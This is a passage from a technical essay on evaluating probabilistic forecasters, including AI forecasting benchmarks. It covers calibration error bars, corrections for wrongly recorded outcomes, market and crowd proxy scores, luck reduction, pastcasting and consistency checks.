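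A model can also be calibrated by forecasting the average within each group of questions. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, study whether language models can tell when they have enough evidence to answer, such as when diagnosing a patient from partial test results. A model that always forecast a case's average success rate, regardless of which results it had seen, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help decide whether to order another test.

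### Recommended practice

An evaluator can simulate outcomes to check how much of an apparent calibration fault luck would explain. The evaluator keeps the forecasts, draws new outcomes at random using the stated probabilities, and redraws the reliability diagram, repeating this a few thousand times. The range that holds the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies in a bin is called a consistency band. For ten forecasts of 70%, the band runs from 50% to 90%, and for a hundred, from roughly 62% to 78%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses these bands by default because they show whether luck alone could explain a point's distance from the diagonal. With ten bins, luck could easily put one point outside its 90% band.

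The same simulations show what ECE a calibrated forecaster would get with these forecasts, and an evaluator should publish that number next to the actual ECE. The evaluator should also use few bins, because a single bin needs about 165 forecasts, by the earlier sample-size reasoning, to distinguish a true frequency of 60% from a stated 70% with 80% power.

Published calibration errors should also include the bias correction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives approximate error bars for the terms of the Brier decomposition, with and without the correction.

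All these methods assume independent questions, and Dimitriadis and colleagues caution that real forecasts may not be independent. When questions share causes, the evaluator should resample whole groups, such as every question that depends on one election, and recalculate the calibration error each time. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the calibration error is. Their average is less useful, because resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data. If a single election affects every question, there is only one group to resample, so the evaluator needs forecasts from another period.

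## Correcting for wrongly recorded outcomes

A well-calibrated forecaster can also look miscalibrated because the evaluator has recorded some outcomes wrongly, and adding questions does not help. Suppose an evaluator swaps yes and no on 5% of questions at random, and a forecaster gives 98% to events that do have a 98% chance. The share that the record shows as happening is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%

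The forecaster therefore looks overconfident, while a rival who says 93% looks almost perfectly calibrated. The rival's expected Brier score is also better by 0.0023, although it would be worse by 0.0025 if outcomes were recorded correctly. With about 940 independent questions, there is an 80% chance that the rival's score will be significantly better, even though the rival is the worse forecaster.

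In general, let e0 be the chance that the evaluator records "yes" for an event that did not happen, and e1 the chance that they record "no" for one that did. An event with probability p then has a recorded frequency of

r = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p

Equal flip rates of 5% pull all recorded frequencies towards 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 then has an ECE of 0.025, however many questions there are. Unequal rates produce a different pattern. If a resolver misses 10% of the events that happened and never invents one, events with true probability p are recorded as happening with frequency 0.9p, so a calibrated forecaster seems to overestimate everything. An evaluator who knows the flip rates can correct a reliability diagram by solving for p. With equal rates of 5%, a recorded frequency of 0.932 corrects to (0.932 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.98.

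### Correcting yes/no scores

The same idea works for scores. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, construct scores that use the faulty record but have the same expected value as ordinary scores on the true outcomes. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the ordinary scores for a forecast q when the event does and does not happen, and let C₁ and C₀ be the corrected scores for a recorded yes and a recorded no. The corrected scores have to average to the ordinary one in both cases:

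(1 − e1)C₁ + e1C₀ = S(q, 1)
e0C₁ + (1 − e0)C₀ = S(q, 0)

Solving these equations gives

C₁ = [(1 − e0)S(q, 1) − e1S(q, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)
C₀ = [(1 − e1)S(q, 0) − e0S(q, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Substituting C₁ and C₀ into the first equation confirms it, because the S(q, 0) terms cancel and S(q, 1) has the coefficient [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1]/(1 − e0 − e1), which equals 1. If yeses and noes are each flipped 5% of the time, the corrected score for a recorded yes is 1.056 times the score for a yes minus 0.056 times the score for a no. This compensates for the yeses that the evaluator recorded as noes.

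The table applies the correction to the Brier score for events with a 98% chance.

| Forecast | Corrected score, recorded yes | Corrected score, recorded no | Expected score, uncorrected | Expected score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.053 | 1.014 | 0.0657 | 0.0196 |
| 0.93 | −0.043 | 0.913 | 0.0634 | 0.0221 |

The corrected averages equal the scores the forecasters would expect against the true outcomes, so the better forecaster again scores better. Individual corrected scores can be negative or greater than 1, and only their average is meaningful. Ferro had published an equivalent correction for the Brier score a year earlier. Liu and Chen adapted theirs from machine-learning methods for training on mislabelled data.

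The correction makes scores noisier. The gap between C₁ and C₀ is the ordinary gap divided by 1 − e0 − e1, so compared with scoring on true outcomes, the variance is larger by a factor of

r(1 − r) / [p(1 − p)(1 − e0 − e1)²]

With 5% of outcomes flipped, this factor is 1.23 for events with a 50% chance and 4.0 for events with a 98% chance. The same factor applies to the difference between two forecasters' scores. Distinguishing 98% from 93% takes about 250 questions if every outcome is recorded correctly, and about 980 if 5% are flipped. If the two flip rates add up to 1, the recorded outcomes are unrelated to what happened, so no correction is possible.

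The log score needs extra care because, on a recorded yes, the correction subtracts a multiple of S(q, 0), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. With 5% flips, when the recorded outcome is yes, a forecast of 98% gets a corrected log score of −0.20 and a forecast of 99.9% gets −0.38, and the score keeps improving as the forecast approaches 100%. Over a few questions, a reckless but lucky forecaster could lead by any margin.

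To avoid this, the evaluator can adjust the forecast instead of the score. A forecast of 98% implies a 93.2% chance of a recorded yes, so the evaluator scores 0.932 against the record as usual. The worst possible log score is then −ln 0.05, or 3.0. With the Brier score, this method ranks forecasters the same way as the surrogate rule but multiplies every gap between their scores by (1 − e0 − e1)². *Properization* (2018) does the equivalent for numerical forecasts, adding the known recording noise to the forecast before computing its CRPS. Adjusting the forecast keeps the score proper, but the result does not estimate the score that a perfect record would have given.

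### Estimating the flip rates

If the evaluator assumes flip rates a0 and a1, the corrected score favours a forecast of

(r − a0) / (1 − a0 − a1)

In the 98% example, where the true flip rate is 5%, assuming a rate of 3% favours a forecast of 96%, and assuming 8% favours 100% because the formula gives a value above 1. Moderate errors in the assumed rate don't change the ranking when the competing forecast is far from 98%. The 98% forecaster beats the 93% forecaster as long as the assumed rate is above about 2.5%, but loses to a 100% forecaster if it is above about 5.9%.

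Liu and Chen show how to estimate flip rates without knowing any true outcomes. Three resolvers answer every question independently, and the evaluator counts how often one resolver says yes, how often two both do, and how often all three do. If a share b of the events happened, the expected counts, as shares of all questions, are

b(1 − e1) + (1 − b)e0
b(1 − e1)² + (1 − b)e0²
b(1 − e1)³ + (1 − b)e0³

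If 30% of the events happened (b = 30%) and each resolver flips 5% of outcomes, one resolver will report that 32% of the events happened, two will agree that 27.25% did, and three will agree that 25.73% did. The evaluator can calculate b and the error rates e0 and e1 from these three shares. They also need to know whether more or less than half of the events happened, because resolvers who usually reported the opposite of the truth could produce the same shares.

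The method fails if resolvers make the same mistakes, and AI resolvers seem to. Bosse and colleagues used three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, and the agents disagreed on 131 of 1,499 questions. Two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed on 100 or more with the third agent, which had a different prompt. If the agents' errors had been independent, the overall disagreement rate of 8.7% would mean that each agent was wrong about 3% of the time and a majority vote only about 0.3% of the time. Yet the human check found two swapped answers in 100, even though another model had broken ties. Agreement between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

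### When errors depend on the forecast

The correction also assumes that, for a given true outcome, the chance of a recording error does not depend on the forecast. That assumption fails for the events studied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), which are temperatures above a local record. A day that falls just short of the record is more likely than a cool day to be wrongly recorded as breaking it, and forecasters are also more likely to have given that day a high probability of breaking the record.

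Wessel and colleagues had two plausible records of the weather in 2022. One was the starting state that the European weather centre uses for its operational forecasts, and the other was ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and the operational data 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Two AI models predicted record-breaking events better than the centre's physics-based forecasts when scored against the operational data. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based forecasts had the better Brier score three days ahead.

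Wessel and colleagues then treated each dataset in turn as the truth and the other as a faulty record. Following a method from *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2023), they estimated flip rates separately for each of ten ranges of forecast probability. The AI models scored better whichever dataset was treated as the truth. They also scored better when Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a model of the errors.

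Letting the flip rates vary with the forecast keeps the average score right but makes the score improper. A forecaster who knew the rates could gain by moving a forecast into a range with a more favorable correction. This risk is small for weather models that never saw the rates but larger in a contest with prizes. Wessel and colleagues also treat corrected scores as unreliable when 1 − e0 − e1 is below 0.05.

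### Forecasts of a number

For numerical forecasts, suppose the truth has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the record adds an independent error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. A forecaster gives a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. Leaving out a constant, the log score on a record y is

½ ln v + (y − μ)² / 2v

The recorded outcome has a variance of 1.25, so if the forecaster has the right mean and forecasts a variance of v, the expected score is ½ ln v + 1.25/(2v). This is lowest at v = 1.25, so a forecaster who correctly gives the true variance of 1 scores worse on average than one who gives 1.25.

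Ferro's correction subtracts the error variance from the squared distance:

½ ln v + [(y − μ)² − 0.25] / 2v

The recording error adds 0.25 to the squared distance on average, whatever the true value is. Subtracting 0.25 from the squared distance makes the expected score the same as it would be with the true values, so the best forecast variance is 1 again.

Naveau and Bessac proceed in the opposite direction. They start from the record, work out which true values are plausible, and average the ordinary score over them. Here, a record of y implies that the truth has mean 0.8y and variance 0.2. The estimate is closer to zero than the record is, because a high record is more likely to have a positive error than a negative one. The corrected score is

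½ ln v + [(0.8y − μ)² + 0.2] / 2v

The table shows each score for a forecast with the correct mean and variance.

| Scored against | Record of 0 | Record of 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record, uncorrected | 0 | 2.00 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| The record, with Ferro's correction | −0.125 | 1.875 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| The record, with Naveau and Bessac's correction | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
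| The true value | – | – | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Naveau and Bessac prove that their score never has a higher variance than Ferro's. Averaged over recording errors, Ferro's score equals the ordinary score on the truth, so its variance is that of the ordinary score plus some from the errors. Naveau and Bessac's score is an average of ordinary scores, and averaging never increases variance.

The lower variance comes from knowing the distribution of the truth, which Naveau and Bessac's correction requires in addition to the distribution of the recording errors. Ferro's correction requires only the latter. If the evaluator assumes that the truth has a variance of 2 when it is really 1, Naveau and Bessac's correction favours a forecast variance of 1.21, which is hardly better than no correction. If the evaluator treats all true values as equally likely beforehand, it favours 1.5, which is worse than no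 correction.

*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) scored a wind forecast for a station in Wisconsin. It took the distribution of true wind speeds from an earlier statistical model and the size of the measurement error from another study. It also simulated tests on 1,000 records with a known distribution of the truth. Tests using the corrected score detected imperfect forecasts about as well as tests on the true values did, while tests using the uncorrected score rejected even the perfect forecast too often.

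The long-run distribution of the truth is not enough for Naveau and Bessac's correction when forecasts change with the evidence, because the correction's guarantee covers only a fixed forecast. Suppose the truth is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance 0.5, and a forecaster knows one of them, M. The right forecast has mean M and variance 0.5. With the long-run distribution, the correction favours a mean of 0.8M and a variance of 0.68, so it rewards forecasters for ignoring some of what they know. Fixing this would require the distribution of the truth given M, which is what the forecaster is supposed to supply. Ferro's correction still favours the right forecast, so it is usually the safer choice for comparing informed forecasters.

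### Volatility

Volatility forecasts raise the same problem, because nobody can observe the true variance of an asset's returns. A common proxy, the squared daily return, is very noisy but equals the true variance on average if the expected return is zero. In *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, Patton (2004) calls a score robust if, on average, it ranks any two forecasts the same way against any unbiased proxy as against the true variance.

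The table gives the forecast that does best under each of six scores when returns are normally distributed. Here s is the squared return and h is the forecast.

| Score | Favoured forecast, as a multiple of the true variance |
|---|---|
| Squared error, (s − h)² | 1 |
| QLIKE, ln h + s/h | 1 |
| Squared error of standard deviations, (√s − √h)² | 0.64 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 |
| Squared error of logarithms, (ln s − ln h)² | 0.28 |
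| Squared proportional error, (s/h − 1)² | 3 |

Only squared error and QLIKE are robust. Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde had already found that a score is robust if its second derivative with respect to s does not depend on h. This derivative is 2 for squared error and 0 for QLIKE. When the condition holds, the difference between two forecasts' scores is linear in s, so errors in s that average zero do not change the expected difference. For squared proportional error, the second derivative is 2/h², so the difference is not linear in s.

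Researchers had adopted some of the other scores so that a few extreme days wouldn't dominate the results. Patton shows that using these scores can lead them to choose the worse forecast, and that this helps explain why published comparisons of volatility models often disagree. The distortion is larger when returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and smaller with a less noisy proxy. A user whose losses follow one of these scores should keep it, but the best forecast for that user is then no longer the variance.

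Patton also derives the full, infinite class of robust scores, so evaluators can still choose how heavily to penalize forecasts that are too low. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) shows that any score that always preserves the ranking of forecasts also preserves the expected gap between their scores. Holzmann and Klar extend the results from averages to other moments and to ratios of moments.

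Ferro's correction works for the same reason. Apart from a constant, the normal log score is half of QLIKE with (y − μ)² in place of the squared return. Errors in recording y make (y − μ)² a biased proxy, too high on average by the error variance, and the correction removes this bias.

### Auditing automated resolution

These corrections can't help benchmarks that write and resolve their own questions until the error rate has been measured. In the audit by Bosse and colleagues, one of the two swapped answers was a false yes and the other a false no. If about 30 of the 100 events happened, the same share as in the full set, e1 is about 3% and e0 about 1%. The 95% intervals run from near zero to 17% for e1 and from near zero to 8% for e0, so the audit can't give reliable flip rates for a correction.

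Checking a sample of outcomes can still show how much recording errors might matter. Switching one outcome between yes and no changes the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on that question by twice the gap between their forecasts. If 2% of outcomes were recorded wrongly, the errors could explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.015 lead over GPT-5 only if the two models' forecasts differed by about 0.38 on average on those questions and every error helped Gemini, which is unlikely. But two errors in a sample of 100 are also compatible with a true error rate of 7%, and an average difference of 0.11 would then be enough if every error helped Gemini.

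Errors could plausibly all help one model, because Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver. If it tends to default to "nothing happened" when it finds no news, its forecasts may match its own mistakes in resolving questions. An evaluator should resolve questions with a model that is not competing, or check that the ranking holds under a different resolver.

Bosse and colleagues found that the agents struggled most with databases they had to search through a form, and with events that would have received little coverage. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had happened. Another asked whether a US agency would list certain grants on its website within a set period. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the current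 page's "last updated" date, while Claude Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either found archived copies or recognized that it could not verify the answer. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions, although the human checker cancelled three of 100.

The human check took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking 100 questions takes about 22 hours and checking all 1,499 takes about 325 hours. Estimating a 3% flip rate to within one percentage point would require checking about 1,100 questions for each true outcome. Because checking takes this long, finding and fixing errors makes more sense than estimating flip rates precisely.

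The evaluator can start by checking all 131 questions on which resolvers disagree, which would take 28 hours. Checking a random 200 of the other 1,368 would take another 43 hours. If two of those 200 had wrong outcomes, about 12 errors would probably remain among the unchecked questions, or 0.8% of the benchmark. The checkers should not see the forecasts or the automated answer, and should separately record false yeses, false noes and questions to cancel. The evaluator should drop cancelled questions because the flip-rate formulas don't cover them.

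Evaluators should also check surprising outcomes. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, an event that had a 98% chance but was recorded as not happening has a 72% chance of having happened. But correcting only surprising records favors confident forecasters, because it leaves the errors that made wrong forecasts look right. Evaluators should therefore set the rule for choosing surprising cases before seeing the scores, and estimate the error rate only from questions chosen at random.

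## Reducing luck when each event happens only once

Even a perfect record of outcomes contains luck, and an evaluator cannot replay an election to see how often each candidate would win. Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck, but collecting the answers can be slow. Paleka and colleagues describe the ideal test as asking about future events and scoring the answers as the events resolve, which can take months or years. Several methods extract more information from the available questions or avoid the wait, but each can introduce a bias.

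| Method | What it reduces | Main source of bias | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a market price or crowd average | Outcome luck and waiting | Errors in the price or average | Early comparisons of forecasters who haven't seen it |
| Subtract an estimate of luck from the score | Outcome luck | Wrong assumptions about the event's probability | When the probabilities are known or nearly so |
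| Adjust for question difficulty | Differences between question sets | Skill that varies with difficulty | When forecasters answered different questions |
| Ask about past events | Waiting, and luck through larger samples | Leaked outcomes | Testing changes to an AI system |
| Check logical consistency | The need for outcomes | Consistent but mistaken beliefs | Finding faults in long-range forecasts |

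### Scoring against a market price

On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost $0.60, which suggests that traders think the event is about 60% likely. An evaluator can use this price, m, in place of the outcome and score a forecast q as (q − m)². Sports bettors do something similar when they judge a bet by the bookmaker's final odds instead of the result. This assumes that the final odds are accurate, as Matter of Stats' *Do You Have Closing Line Value?* explains.

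If they are, the evaluator can need far fewer questions. In the earlier example, one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.9 about events with a 70% chance. If the price averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the evaluator needs about 8 questions to tell them apart, instead of 165.

If the price is wrong, it biases the comparison. By the earlier formula, the difference between two forecasters' scores against a target T is (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2T). Subtracting its value at the event's probability p from its value at the price m gives

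bias = 2(q₁ − q₂)(p − m)

A price that is too high therefore favours whoever gave the higher forecast, and vice versa. In the example, a price of 0.78 shrinks the better forecaster's lead from 0.04 to 0.008, and any price above 0.8 puts the worse forecaster ahead.

Over many questions, the bias averages out if the market's errors are unrelated to the difference between the two forecasts, but not if one forecaster knows something the market has missed. Suppose forecaster 1 gives the true probability p and forecaster 2 copies the market price m. Forecaster 1 should lead by (p − m)², but the bias is twice as large and favors forecaster 2, who gets a perfect score of zero on every question and appears to lead by (p − m)².

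AI models do copy market prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given market forecasts in its prompt, it matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market's. Copying would have earned the best score before those questions resolved, because ForecastBench (2025) scored market questions against the crowd forecast until the outcome was known.

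Hiding the price helps, but an AI system with web access may find it anyway. Scoring against a price from after the forecasts are due is safer, because nobody can copy it. This rewards forecasters who anticipate how the market will move, but it still penalizes those who spot a mistake that the market never corrects.

Price-based scores cannot show that a forecaster beats the market, because nothing scores better than the price itself. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) makes the related point that if the market's temperature forecast is the best estimate given everything traders know, including all public forecasts, then no public forecast can have a lower expected squared error. Testing that assumption requires outcomes.

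### Scoring against a crowd average

For the many questions that have no market, an evaluator can use the forecasters' average as the stand-in. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) study such scores in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* and prove the condition given earlier, that squared error is strictly proper if and only if the stand-in is right on average.

A plain average usually fails this condition because it is too cautious. In an example from the paper, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. Two people each flip it once in private, and both see heads. Each should then give the next flip a 68% chance of heads. Someone who knew about both flips would say 76%, but the average of the two forecasts is 68%.

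Witkowski and colleagues therefore sharpen the average forecast a by pushing it away from 50%:

sharpened average = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

Sharpening with an exponent of 2 turns an average of 70% into 84%. The right amount of sharpening depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both people had watched the same flip, 68% would be correct and any sharpening would add bias. The exponent came from earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, which also supplied the data for the test.

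The test covered 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, the researchers picked the better forecaster by scoring forecasts on up to 30 questions against the sharpened average, then checked the choice against outcomes on 30 other questions. They estimate that with 30 questions, scoring against the sharpened average identified the truly better forecaster 73% of the time, and scoring against outcomes did so 82% of the time. Both figures are probably a little high, because the calculation treats all pairs as equally easy to tell apart. The sharpened average did slightly better than outcomes with four questions or fewer, and outcomes did better with more, as one would expect if the average has less noise but some bias.

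Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five methods of scoring people against their peers, including proxy scoring, on 14 datasets. They used each method to choose the top forecasters without looking at outcomes, then averaged only those forecasters' predictions. These averages were consistently more accurate than four existing ways of combining the whole crowd's predictions, and the choice among the five scoring methods made no significant difference.

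These results come from human crowds. If AI forecasters share mistakes, scoring against their average forecast will penalize a system that avoids those mistakes. A crowd average is better suited to provisional decisions, such as which forecasters to keep in a tournament before any questions resolve, than to a final ranking.

### Subtracting luck from the score

An evaluator can also keep the real outcome and subtract an estimate of how lucky it was. The expected score stays the same if the estimate averages zero, and the score becomes less noisy if the estimate tracks the actual luck. Statisticians call this kind of estimate a control variate.

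In an 80,000-hand poker match, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by what players consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) developed AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from such results.

Suppose the next card has a one in four chance of being a heart. The evaluator estimates that a heart would make a player's position worth 70 chips and any other card would make it worth −10, which averages 10. If a heart comes, the evaluator subtracts 60 chips from the player's final result. Otherwise, the evaluator adds 20. These adjustments average zero:

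0.25 × (−60) + 0.75 × 20 = 0

They would still average zero if 70 and −10 were bad estimates, as long as the chance of a heart was right. Better estimates only remove more of the luck.

AIVAT makes this adjustment for every card. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, as with a computer program, AIVAT also adjusts for the player's own random choices and averages over the other private cards that player could have held. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation of results by 68%, so the evaluator needed about a tenth as many hands.

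In forecasting, the outcome y plays the part of the card, and a market price m can supply its probability. To compare two forecasters, the evaluator adds the following term to the difference in their Brier scores:

2c(q₁ − q₂)(y − m)

where c is a number between 0 and 1. If the price is right, this term averages zero, and it multiplies the variance of the difference by (1 − c)². If the price is wrong, the term adds a bias of 2c(q₁ − q₂)(p − m). At c = 1 the outcome cancels completely, and the result is the same as scoring against the price. At c = 0.5 the evaluator removes three-quarters of the variance in exchange for half the bias.

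The tradeoff can help even when the price is somewhat wrong. For the forecasters who say 0.7 and 0.9, with c = 0.5, the evaluator needs about 115 questions instead of 165 if the price is always 0.78, but about 660 if the price is always 0.85.

Poker players know the composition of the deck, so AIVAT's adjustments average zero by construction. The forecasting version relies on the assumption that the market's errors are unrelated to the forecasters' disagreements. This is plausible when comparing two versions of a system that both ignore the market, but not when one of them may have found information that traders lack or copies the price.

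The evaluator should choose the market, when to read its price, and c before seeing the results, because tuning these choices on the results can produce false conclusions. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrate a similar problem in poker in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They took 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and 13 professionals, and tuned the estimated values of positions on those same hands. When they tuned for low variance, all 14 players appeared to be winning heavily, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By tuning differently, they could get overwhelming statistical evidence either that Pluribus was winning or that it was losing.

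### Adjusting for question difficulty

New AI models appear every few months, so a long-running benchmark has to compare forecasters that answered different questions. Suppose forecaster A scores a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.08, and forecaster B scores 0.15 on questions where the market scored 0.16. A has the better raw score, but B beat the market by 0.01 while A trailed it by 0.02.

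ForecastBench makes this kind of adjustment. On its main leaderboard, it subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score on every market question. The market price comes from the day the forecasts are due. Its other questions, which it generates from sources such as economic data, have no market price, so it estimates their difficulty from the scores themselves:

score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + noise

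The benchmark fits all the effects together. A question gets a high difficulty if forecasters did worse on it than on other questions, and a forecaster gets a good rating for doing better than others on the same questions.

Subtracting the market's score also removes some outcome luck, because an unexpected outcome worsens both scores. With a 70% chance of the event, a forecast of 0.9 and a market price of 0.8, the adjusted score has one-sixteenth the variance of the raw score. But this doesn't help compare forecasters who answered the same questions, since the evaluator subtracts the same amount from each. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, confirms on 25 rounds of ForecastBench that the adjustment leaves such rankings unchanged.

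ForecastBench's developers tested their method on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score and 0.81 for Metaculus's Peer Score, which compares each forecaster with others on the same question. The simulations included cases in which a question's difficulty for the market was a relatively poor guide to its difficulty for the forecasters, but real data can depart from the model in other ways.

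One such departure is that a forecaster's lead or deficit relative to the market may depend on the question. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher (worse), the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. On questions where the market did 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's score relative to the market would therefore improve by about 0.033 without any gain in skill. Part of this pattern comes from luck in the outcomes, because an upset hurts a confident market's score more than a cautious forecaster's.

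Dominus also grouped questions by price, which does not depend on the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and the difference between the extreme groups was 0.035. Among the 90 strongest entries, that difference was only 0.013. Allowing for the mix of questions that the human superforecasters answered changed their adjusted score by just 0.0006.

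Comparing forecasters across time requires another assumption. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 answered none of the questions that the superforecasters had answered seven months before its release. On market questions, a fair comparison between them assumes the market was equally good in both periods. On other questions, the comparison relies on models that answered some of the same questions as GPT-4.5 and some of the same questions as the superforecasters. An evaluator can make both comparisons more reliable by giving every new entrant some of the questions that earlier entrants answered, if those questions have not yet resolved and forecasters can update their answers.

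If the prompt includes a price, the evaluator should also publish the score for copying it. Dominus calculates that in August 2026 a forecaster who repeated the price in ForecastBench's prompts would have scored 70.93% on the Brier Index. The market itself scored slightly higher, at 72.26%, because the price in the prompt was ten days old.

Vaticinus Research tests more directly whether forecasters add information beyond the price. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the forecasts and measures how much the fit improves. This measure works for large groups of forecasts but is too noisy to rank individual systems. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half at random, the rankings from the two halves had a reliability of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

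### Forecasting past events

In pastcasting, a forecaster answers questions that have already resolved, using only information from before the outcome. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes Bench to the Future 3, which has 1,907 such questions (1,515 yes/no and 392 numeric). Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages saved before it resolved. An AI agent searches this archive as if it were the live web before forecasting. A full run takes hours and costs about $2,000.

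Pastcasting reduces the effect of luck on scores by providing many more questions, though each outcome still depends on luck as much as before. It also lets a developer rerun the same questions with one thing changed. FutureSearch ran the same models with different research software and found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better with OpenAI's software than with FutureSearch's own. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant difference at a similar level of effort. If FutureSearch had used live questions, the news and the question mix would have changed between the two tests.

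Even this many questions cannot separate close competitors. FutureSearch's own system led the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. With that precision, the benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.004. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005, and detecting a gap that small would take more than 100,000 questions. The real margin of error is probably wider than 0.003, because the questions cover only May and June 2026 and one surprising event could affect many of them.

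The main risk is leakage, where the forecaster has access to the outcome through the archive or the model's training data. FutureSearch blocks documents dated after the simulated forecast date, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. If a model would otherwise have an average Brier score of 0.125, knowing the answers to 8% of the questions would improve its score by 0.010, as much as FutureSearch's lead. Adding questions would not correct this error, which favours newer models because their training data usually extends later.

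Claude Opus 5 has a reported training cutoff of May 2026, very close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes several checks for leakage, including asking the model to recall the outcomes and reading records of its work. The checks found no contamination, but FutureSearch still treats the model's first place as more provisional than the other results.

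A developer who tests many changes on the same questions can also end up with a system that does better on those questions than on others. FutureSearch used this benchmark to develop its own system, so part of that system's lead may come from being tuned to these questions. FutureSearch therefore relies on live tournaments for its final test, and says that rankings from pastcasting have tracked rankings on live questions. Pastcasting is best for choosing between versions of a system, with a smaller live test to confirm the choice. It cannot test ten-year forecasts, because any current model has already learned about most of the past ten years.

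### Checking consistency without outcomes

A forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election must be wrong about at least one of them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such rules to test AI forecasters before any questions resolve. One compares the probability of an event with the probability of its opposite, which should add up to 100%. Another checks that

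P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

One way to measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule is to treat the forecasts as prices and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the total is ten points away from the required 100%, and the measure is 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off in total, but the measure is about 0.057 because the same gap matters more near certainty.

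The researchers compared these measures with Brier scores for a range of forecasters built on language models. For the rule about A and B above, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. Other rules were much less informative. For example, the correlation for opposites was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Some of the relationship probably reflects general ability, since error rates on a standard knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

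FutureSearch looks for forecasts that are inconsistent even though they break no rule of probability. For example, an agent might give Russia an 8% chance of invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of invading Austria. These forecasts imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria. A language model reviews each agent's forecasts, changes those that do not fit together, and records the size of each change.

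Among nine agents, those whose forecasts needed less change were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 26 differed significantly on this measure, compared with 22 on Brier scores from 1,430 questions. Separating more pairs does not make the measure a better test of accuracy, because the differences it detects may be in something other than accuracy.

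Consistent forecasts can still be wrong because consistency rules only constrain how probabilities relate to each other. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks by Paleka and colleagues, as does one who gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10% when the event's true probability is 30%. A forecaster who is certain of the wrong election result and derives every other forecast from it can be consistent but badly wrong on hundreds of questions.

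Fixing an inconsistency guarantees some improvement, but it may be small. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Whichever happens, the two Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26. Changing both forecasts to 50% lowers the average to 0.25. If the event's true probability is 90%, almost all of the forecasting error remains.

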